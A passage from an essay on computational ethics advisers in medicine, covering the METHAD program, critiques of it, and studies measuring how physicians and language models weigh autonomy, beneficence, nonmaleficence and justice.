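Meier and colleagues call the results promising for so little data and say that METHAD would need hundreds more cases. They only wanted to find out whether a program could learn to give reasonable recommendations at all, and it evidently could. In one example, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its severe side effects, though the treatment works well and the child's prospects are very good. METHAD recommended continuing, as the ethicists did.

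### The patients METHAD would have treated by force

At first METHAD did badly with competent patients who refuse a treatment that would greatly benefit them. The usual textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. Since it recommended treatment from 0.5 upwards, it could recommend treatment even when their answer was 0.1. This is a much graver mistake than any MedEthEx could make, because METHAD would be recommending treatment against the patient's will, while MedEthEx could only recommend talking to him again.

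Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that METHAD went wrong because it had learned that a treatment with great benefits and little risk is generally a good idea. Patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and beneficence favoured the same decision in the vast majority of training cases. The few cases in which patients refused, mostly for religious reasons, had too little influence on the weights.

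The way the map works probably added to the difficulty. A patient's capacity should strengthen the case for treatment when he wants it and weaken it when he refuses, and one link with a fixed weight cannot do both. Several nodes combined can produce both effects, but the genetic algorithm is unlikely to find such a combination unless enough of its examples require it.

The team fixed the problem by adding variations of cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor. METHAD then gave the right answer in an example where a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. In Meier and colleagues' plot of the successive updates, the output rises steeply at first, because the benefits are enormous and the risks minimal, and then falls below 0.5 as the patient's capacity takes effect. This rise and fall, though it resembles a person changing their mind, may only reflect how many links each value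 passes through to reach the output.

It is hard to call this learning. Meier and colleagues already knew which answer they wanted, because most ethicists agree that a competent patient may refuse treatment even if he will die. When the program gave a different answer, they added examples until it gave the one they wanted. Pontier and Hoorn did the same thing with two extra points, but anyone who reads their paper can see the rule and object to it. It would be much harder to tell from METHAD's weights that somebody had strengthened autonomy on purpose.

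It was reasonable to correct a program that would force transfusions on people, and the team could describe the correction as reflective equilibrium, since they compared the program's answers with their considered judgments and adjusted it. But the episode shows that METHAD's balance depends on which cases are selected. MedEthEx's rule had to agree with every training case, so a single religious patient was enough to put full autonomy above everything else. METHAD's algorithm searches for the weights that best fit the answers overall, so many ordinary cases can outweigh a few refusals. Autonomy would have had more weight from the start if the casebooks had included more Jehovah's Witnesses, even though how often casebooks include a type of patient has no bearing on what doctors owe such patients.

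"Learning" is a fairer word in the case of the child with leukaemia. Nobody specified how much a good prognosis should count against months of nausea. METHAD found weights that gave the ethicists' answer, and similar weights worked for most cases it had not been trained on.

However, those weights are not necessarily the ethicists' own. Each model had 54 weights, fitted to about 46 original cases and whatever variations the team had added. Many different sets of weights can fit so few examples, just as several pairs of numbers fitted Pontier and Hoorn's six cases. Two of the thirty models could give the same output for every patient in the database but weight autonomy quite differently, and they might then give different outputs for the next patient.

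Benoît Alcaraz, Aleks Knoks and David Streit have since proposed a more direct method. They start from the philosophical idea that whether an action is right depends on the weights of the reasons for and against it. Their program estimates these weights from cases with known verdicts and uses them to judge new cases. Each number then has a clear meaning as the strength of a particular reason. The method still requires agreed verdicts, and an estimate from one set of cases will mislead if, as Dancy holds, the force of the same reason changes from case to case.

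The repaired METHAD treats the two patients who refuse the antibiotic differently from both MedEthEx and Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner. Its form has a question about whether the patient is capable but none about irrational fear. Both men are competent adults who refuse an almost certain cure. If the physician enters "fully capable" for both, her answers are identical, so METHAD must give the same advice about the man with the phobia as about the man with the religious belief. She can distinguish them only by calling the fearful man "moderately capable". That may be accurate, since capacity includes being able to reason about treatment, but she would have to decide it before METHAD could weigh anything. METHAD also evaluates only giving the antibiotic, so its advice would not cover whether she should go back and talk to either man.

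### What the commentators objected to

On their project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than two dozen groups of authors who have commented on the program. Many of the commentaries appeared in *The American Journal of Bioethics* in July 2022, with an editorial.

Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, call METHAD a "technically sweet solution to a non-problem". They complain that its makers never explained why artificial intelligence is the right way to help with ethical decisions. Meier later explained that ethics committees do important but laborious work, and that doctors sometimes wait a long time for an answer. The delay is a real problem, but a quick answer is of little use to a doctor who still has to ask the committee because the program is wrong about one patient in four.

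In their commentary *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022), Barwise and Pickering object that the team defined the problem poorly. They also question how representative the training cases are and whether anyone can program the ethical framework at all. The doubt about the cases seems well founded. Textbook editors choose cases because they are instructive, so the cases are a poor guide to what usually happens on a ward, and three patients cannot represent psychiatry.

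Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, an editorial in the same issue, make the strongest argument about accuracy. They compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can become better than radiologists because their training includes early scans that radiologists thought were clear but whose correct answer was established when the patient later turned out to have cancer. METHAD learns only from the answers of committees, or of ethicists predicting what committees would say, so at best it can learn to match committees' judgments.

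They suggest that a program could get around this by learning from a great many committees. It could average out the mistakes of any one of them, and would probably do better than a single doctor in a hurry. That is plausible for random mistakes, but averaging would not remove a bias that most committees share.

They also doubt that easy cases prepare a program for hard ones. A painful emergency operation is clearly worthwhile if it will very probably save an unconscious adult's life. But in the case of Charlie Gard, a gravely ill British baby, the question was whether to put him through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. A program could apply the trade-off between pain and prospects that it learned from the emergency operation, but nobody knows whether that trade-off still holds. A tumour in a new patient will probably look much like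 the tumours in the training scans, but there is no similar reason to expect moral trade-offs to carry over to new cases.

For such cases Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose a more modest use. METHAD could show which weights lead to stopping treatment and which lead to continuing it, and people would choose between them. A committee that disagreed with its advice could also identify the source of the disagreement. Its members might decide, for instance, that beneficence deserved more weight in this case, and would then have to explain why. This seems the best use anyone has suggested for such a program, because it would help even when the program is wrong. However, it requires the committee to think independently. Rahimzadeh and colleagues mention anchoring bias, people's tendency to rely on the first piece of evidence they receive, however weak. A committee that began its meeting with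 METHAD's 0.8 might try to justify that number instead of questioning it.

One of Coin and Dubljević's two criticisms of the numbers is that many of the inputs are subjective, so different users would get different advice about the same patient. They are right. The two nurses had the same problem with MedEthEx in the case of the woman on morphine, and with METHAD they could disagree on twenty answers instead of a few. METHAD lets users see how the advice changes with each answer, which might help if the nurses tried several.

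Coin and Dubljević also criticise METHAD's output for having no neutral midpoint, which they say biases it towards intervention. Taken literally, this matters little, because only an output of exactly 0.5 would be neutral, and few outputs will be exactly 0.5, though METHAD counts that value as approval. Meier and colleagues also chose a number over a plain yes or no partly so that users could recognise borderline cases. The criticism is stronger if it concerns what a middling number means. An output near 0.5 might come from strong reasons on both sides or from a doctor knowing hardly anything about the patient, and these call for different responses. Coin and Dubljević's own model uses a separate value of 0 for missing information. METHAD's first answers about refusals by competent patients are much better evidence of a bias towards intervention than the threshold is.

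Their complaint that METHAD counts outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, is less convincing. An operation can lengthen a patient's life and also leave her in pain, and a doctor who enters both has counted each outcome only once.

DeMarco and Ford, who had defended balancing against specification in 2006, criticized METHAD with Susannah Rose in *Implicit Fuzzy Specifications, Inferior to Explicit Balancing* (2022). The title calls METHAD's network of weights a specification, although specification was supposed to be the alternative to weighing. DeMarco and Ford's earlier work suggests why. In the deliberative balancing they defended, a person's reasons show when she would decide differently. METHAD's weights are fixed before the patient arrives. A user can look up the weight of a link, but the only reason for it is that this number brought the outputs closer to the training answers.

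A doctor can change an input to see when METHAD would decide differently, as Meier and colleagues could point out in reply. Most doctors can't offer as much about their own intuitions. But a doctor who learns that the advice would change if the patient were less capable still doesn't know why it should.

Others asked for caution about the whole project, including Gundersen and Bærøe, whose *Ethical Algorithmic Advice* (2022) is subtitled "some reasons to pause and think twice". *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making*, a systematic review of the reasons on both sides, reports a fear that reducing ethical decisions to statistical correlations could limit patients' autonomy. It also finds that the debate has neglected justice, explicability and how people and machines interact.

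Later in 2022, Meier, Hein and colleagues replied to some of the commentaries in *Clinical Ethics: To Compute, or Not to Compute?* They separate criticisms of how they developed METHAD from criticisms of using such systems in hospitals at all. The distinction is useful because more cases and better questions could answer many criticisms of the first kind without affecting the second. The editorial's argument about committees is hard to place in either group, because it concerns METHAD's training data but adding more committee decisions would not answer it.

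The original paper ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. It suggested that METHAD could help train medical students, or give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. It also said that such programs might one day replace human decisions in some settings. Meier is more cautious in 2026. He writes that use in hospitals would require agreement with ethicists much higher than 75 per cent, and that people should make the real decisions for now. He would also like a program that gives a definite recommendation and explains it in words, which METHAD cannot do.

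## How do physicians and language models weigh the principles in practice?

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. They already give a definite recommendation and explain it in words, as Meier wanted a future program to do. Pontier and Hoorn entered weights for the four principles into their reasoner, but nobody has done this with language models, so researchers have to infer from the models' answers how much each principle counts, as they do with people.

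### Stated weights and actual judgments

The simplest way to find out how people weigh the principles is to ask them. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, did this with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland. She added truth-telling and confidentiality to the usual four principles, giving six principles and 15 pairs. For each pair, the students said which principle mattered more and how strongly, on a scale up to 9. Page then used a technique called the analytic hierarchy process to turn each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1.

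Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25. Autonomy, justice and confidentiality had 0.16 each, beneficence 0.15 and truth-telling 0.12. Individual students differed a lot. One gave nonmaleficence 0.48 and autonomy 0.07, while another gave confidentiality 0.47. The students' own comparisons were also rather inconsistent. Someone who thinks autonomy is three times as important as beneficence, and beneficence twice as important as truth-telling, should think autonomy is six times as important as truth-telling. The inventor of the technique recommends a score of no more than 0.10 for this kind of inconsistency, and the students averaged 0.32.

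The students also read four cases, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses, and rated how ethical the action in each was. None of the weights correlated significantly with any of the ratings, so students who gave autonomy a high weight judged the transfusion much as the others did. Page concluded that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when they decide.

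I would not go that far on this evidence.

The students' weights did not predict their judgments. One possible reason is that the study compared the ratings with one weight at a time, whereas a judgment about the transfusion should depend on the difference between the weights a student gives to beneficence and autonomy. Some students may also have doubted that a parent's refusal on behalf of a child is a matter of autonomy. Page suggests that the details of a case change the weights, which Ross would have expected, since he thought general rules could not settle particular conflicts. Whatever the reason, a hospital should not use a questionnaire like this one to set an adviser's weights.

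### Fifty cases without an accepted answer

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, inferring the weights from people's choices. Their instrument, VALUEPRISM, consists of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and a statistical method for analysing the answers. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures and sedation are out of proportion to the likely benefit. The doctor must either insert a new line and keep her on the ventilator or take her off it and give comfort care.

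The language model GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, some because the patient's capacity or a surrogate's authority already settled the matter. Two physicians approved each of the remaining 50.

Twenty-five physicians in the United States then chose an option in every case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.244, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70 per cent of the votes.

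The builders of MedEthEx had assumed that experts mostly agree, and another study seems to support them. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave five physicians 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy and found a kappa of 0.77. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Most doctors would say that her parents have to consent before the surgeon operates. Chandak and colleagues deliberately left out cases with a widely accepted answer like this, so the two results are compatible, and how far physicians agree depends largely on which cases they get. A program could learn from agreed answers in cases like the girl's, but physicians have no agreed answer for the premature baby.

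### Models that rarely change their answer

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave the same 50 cases to 12 language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model to act as an experienced physician and asked it about each case ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the cases. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers stopped telling the models to choose between the two options, about 99 per cent of the responses still recommended one of them.

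Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, found similar consistency in five models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each model about 60 dilemmas three times, and the models gave the same answer each time in 85 to 100 per cent of cases. Agreement between models was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. The small model Llama-3-8B caused much of the disagreement, since it approved the proposed action only 17 per cent of the time, against 39 to 44 per cent for the others. The researchers set no correct answers, so their figures do not establish that Llama was too cautious. Their scenarios had a median length of 18 words, so they left out most of the circumstances a doctor would want to know before weighing the principles.

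Consistency is acceptable in a single adviser. Nobody asked the physicians about each case ten times, but a doctor who gave a different answer each time would be alarming. Consistency becomes a problem when many people use the same adviser, because everyone who consults one model about a hard case probably gets the same recommendation, whereas the patients of 25 physicians get a mixture.

Consulting a second model is of limited help because models tend to agree with one another more than physicians do. In VALUEPRISM, pairs of models chose the same option in 60 to 92 per cent of the cases, compared with 38 to 82 per cent for pairs of physicians.

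Chandak and colleagues also tested whether three of the models were reacting to the wording of the cases. Paraphrasing a case changed fewer than 9 per cent of the answers, and asking again with the same wording changed 3 per cent. Reversing the morally important details, such as which treatment the patient preferred, changed 23 per cent. This is good evidence that the models respond to more than phrasing. Still, more than three quarters of the answers stayed the same after the reversal, which seems a lot if some of those details were the patient's own wishes.

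### Inferring weights from choices

To infer the weights, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option in each case +1 on every principle it promotes, −1 on every principle it violates and 0 on the rest. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Subtracting one option's labels from the other's gives a difference from −2 to +2 for each principle.

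The researchers then found the four weights that best predict each decision-maker's choices from these differences:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = (*w*A × ΔA) + (*w*B × ΔB) + (*w*N × ΔN) + (*w*J × ΔJ)

Δ is the difference on a principle, *w* is its weight, and the letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing option 1 to the probability of choosing option 2. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The table gives the shares for the physicians' pooled votes and for seven of the 12 models.

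| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
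| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The last four models in the table were outliers. Their shares were further from the pooled physicians' shares than those of 95 per cent of individual physicians were, mainly because these models gave autonomy only 6 to 13 per cent.

Chandak and colleagues emphasise that, with the four shares taken together, the other eight models fell within the physicians' range. The figures for autonomy alone are less reassuring. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians did as a group, and six gave it less than 16.7 per cent, the lowest share that any of the 25 physicians gave it.

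The weights differed significantly from an equal weighting of the four principles for 10 of the 12 models but only 11 of the 25 physicians. The test counts a model's ten nearly identical answers to a case as ten separate pieces of evidence, whereas each physician answered each case once, so this difference does not mean that models have firmer priorities than physicians.

### How large are these differences?

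The shares look more extreme than the choices behind them. To calculate a principle's share, Chandak and colleagues divide its weight by 0.262, raise *e* to the power of the result, and divide that by the total for all four principles. They picked 0.262 because it best recovered the known weights of 500 simulated decision-makers. Because the divisor is so small, a modest gap between two weights becomes a large ratio between their shares.

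We can convert the shares back into weights to predict choices. GPT-5.2's shares are 67.6 per cent for beneficence and 6.1 per cent for autonomy, so its weight for beneficence is higher by 0.262 × ln(67.6/6.1) = 0.63. Suppose that one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and both are neutral on the remaining principles. The differences are +2 and −2, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.63 = 1.26, and the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose beneficence 78 per cent of the time. For the pooled physicians, whose shares are 44 per cent for autonomy and 29 per cent for beneficence, the same calculation predicts a nearly even split, with 55 per cent choosing autonomy.

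The figure of 78 per cent is also odd because GPT-5.2 gave almost the same answer every time in 80 per cent of the cases. If it had put beneficence first in every conflict with autonomy, the fitted weights would have been much further apart. The most likely explanation is that it chose beneficence nearly every time in some cases and autonomy nearly every time in others, because of details that the labels do not record. If so, the four weights describe its average tendency but not how it decides a particular case. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure how priorities change with the clinical context, which doctors have to judge at the bedside.

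The tendency can also change between versions of a model. When the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, autonomy's share was 12.0 per cent, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and the model's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. That was just enough to bring the newer model inside the physicians' range. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and these may weigh the principles differently again.

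### Relabelling the cases

The weights depend on the labels as well as on the choices. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians relabel the cases without seeing the original labels. On average, two physicians agreed on 59 per cent of the labels. In 83 per cent of their disagreements, one thought the principle had no bearing on the option and the other thought it did. They seldom disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a principle.

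The researchers then changed each label for which most of the physicians who had rated it preferred a particular alternative, and recalculated the weights from the same choices. This changed 38 of the 400 labels, but the highest-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four principles for only two. The models' order by distance from the physicians was more stable. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest.

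It is therefore fairly clear that GPT-5.2 chose differently from these physicians, but less clear which principles explain the difference. The two nurses who disagreed about the woman on morphine had a similar problem with autonomy.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how the principles are defined. In VALUEPRISM, an option violates nonmaleficence if it "fails to prevent foreseeable harm", and violates beneficence if it fails to pursue an available benefit. Withholding a life-saving drug could therefore score −1 on both. MedEthEx's scores overlapped in the same way. When two labels tend to change together, it is hard to tell statistically which one influenced a choice.

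### MedEthEx's arithmetic in reverse

VALUEPRISM's differences are like MedEthEx's duty differences, but they use a shorter scale and include justice. Anderson and colleagues used the duty differences to derive a rule for what a health worker should do, starting from answers they considered right. Chandak and colleagues use theirs to describe the priorities of people or models, based on whatever those people or models chose.

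Chandak and colleagues' method can make decisions look more consistent with fixed weights than they are. No set of fixed weights fits MedEthEx's four training cases, for example, but the method would still return the closest set. If a physician followed MedEthEx's rule exactly, her four percentages would not show that she treats every fully autonomous refusal as final.

The physicians' figure of 44 per cent for autonomy describes how 25 unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, tended to choose. Hospitals would need a further reason to program it into an adviser. Chandak and colleagues do not suggest doing so, and they say that medicine has no single correct weighting.

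One option under discussion is to ask several models with different priorities. A doctor might then get an argument for autonomy from one model and an argument for beneficence from another. But somebody would have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and both decisions would affect how much weight each principle gets.

### Raising a consideration and weighing it

A model that nearly always recommends the same option may still explain the case for the other one. Chandak and colleagues used a second language model to sort the explanations' sentences by principle, and two reviewers accepted its labels for about 86 per cent of them. On average, the explanations mentioned 86 per cent of the principles that the labels placed on each side. The physician who asks about the premature baby would therefore probably read about both the parents' wishes and the baby's suffering, whichever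 option the model recommended.

*PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests this ability. Its 3,648 questions consist of 2,182 multiple-choice questions about medical ethics and 1,466 open-ended ones based on case commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. For each open-ended question, experts approved a list of points, usually four or five, that a good answer should raise. An answer gets one mark for each point it covers fully and half a mark for each it covers partly. In one case, doctors must choose between discharging a patient and restraining him, and the authors regard both options as clinically valid.

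OpenAI's o3 scored 80.7 per cent on the open-ended questions and 74.4 per cent on the multiple-choice ones. Google's much smaller Gemma3-27B scored 65.5 per cent on the multiple-choice questions but 40.1 per cent on the open-ended ones, so a model can answer questions about what the principles mean and still fail to identify when they apply. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

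Hong and colleagues use the principles as a checklist, and the principles work well for that purpose. A model helps a tired doctor when it reminds her to ask who will look after the patient at home. But the score mainly reflects how many of the experts' points an answer covers, so two answers could raise the same points, recommend opposite options, and receive nearly the same score.

### Changing the instructions

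The people who install a model in a hospital can seldom retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Mugu and colleagues tried this with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. At first the models agreed with the majority of the five physicians in 22 to 27 of the 44 autonomy cases. After the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts, the models agreed in 38 to 40.

The improvement is large, but the researchers measured it on the same 44 cases they had used to revise the prompts. Some of the revised prompts also hinted strongly at the answer. Gemini's first answer in one case was that the surgeon could operate on the girl's elbow because surgery was in her interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the question as whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini's answer changed to no. A doctor who already knows to ask about consent has little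 need for that answer. METHAD's builders had corrected their program in a similar way.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more general instructions. Ten publicly downloadable models were given one of three written ethical policies or no policy. One policy came from the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles for physicians, another came from the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and the third was a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 more abstract questions. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each principle. Their combined scores matched human ratings nearly as well as the human raters matched one another.

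The policies affected autonomy and justice more than beneficence. On the clinical dilemmas, the WHO policy raised the models' average score for justice from 1.36 to 1.53 and for autonomy from 1.64 to 1.73, while the average for beneficence fell from 1.89 to 1.87. Beneficence had little room to rise because the maximum score is 2.

No policy suited every model. The WHO policy gave eight of the ten models their best overall score on the clinical dilemmas, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.57 to 1.25, with losses on all four principles. The instruction to do no harm considerably reduced OLMo-2's scores for autonomy and justice and did not even improve its score for nonmaleficence.

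These scores measure how well an answer attends to each principle, not which principle prevails. With the WHO policy, the model MiMo-7B improved on all four principles. A model can do this when it is scored on whether its answers mention fairness or informed consent, but a doctor who must decide whether to keep the baby on the ventilator cannot satisfy everyone's reasons equally well.

The overall score averages the four principles, which gives them equal weight. On this average, the WHO policy beats the AMA policy by 1.77 to 1.76 for Phi-4 and by 1.78 to 1.76 for GLM-4. If we leave out justice, as METHAD does, the AMA policy wins by 1.84 to 1.82 and 1.86 to 1.85, respectively. The margins are tiny, but the ranking reverses even though the answers are the same. Equal weights may be a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but they need justification as much as Pontier and Hoorn's 0.74 does.

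In Yang and colleagues' procedure for recommending a policy, whoever installs the model first names the principle that matters most. The procedure then rules out any policy that puts the model's score on any principle more than 0.1 below its score without a policy. From the remaining policies, it selects the one with the highest score on the chosen principle, rather than the highest average. This would have protected Llama-3-8B's users from the WHO policy. The method is also clear and a colleague could check it, as principlism's critics had asked. But a person still has to decide which principle comes first, and that decision applies to every patient the model advises, whether the case concerns a refused antibiotic or the last free bed.

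### Principlism by default

Clinicians can use AI tools for ethical decisions without waiting for a hospital to install them. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes a study that rated ChatGPT's moral competence as "medium" and found that a newer version was better at evaluating moral arguments. The researchers thought that future versions might help physicians with complex ethical decisions or help medical students practise on invented cases.

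Stroud and Sharp describe more modest jobs for AI agents in clinical ethics, such as summarising a patient's record, finding the laws and hospital policies that apply, and drafting notes after a family meeting. None of these jobs requires the agent to weigh one principle against another, although a summary that leaves out an old advance directive could change the decision. They also mention systems meant to support the ethical analysis itself, including a bioethics adviser that Dutta Roy presented.

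The builders of MedEthEx and METHAD chose principlism and gave their reasons. A clinician who consults a general chatbot may get principlist advice without anyone having chosen that approach for her case. Rahimzadeh reports in *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems* that ChatGPT favours principlism, and that in her team's experiments it applied other approaches only when specifically asked. She worries that this could further sideline the perspectives of marginalised groups. Some developers also deliberately give their models similar values. Chandak and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in the constitution for its Claude models, tells them to weigh people's autonomy, their wellbeing, protection from harm and fair treatment.

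A clinician can ask for a casuist's or a feminist ethicist's view of her case instead, if she knows these approaches exist. She will find it harder to correct the weights the model gives to the principles. She could tell it to give autonomy more weight, but Chandak and colleagues leave open whether such instructions reliably change a model's priorities, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the effect is limited.
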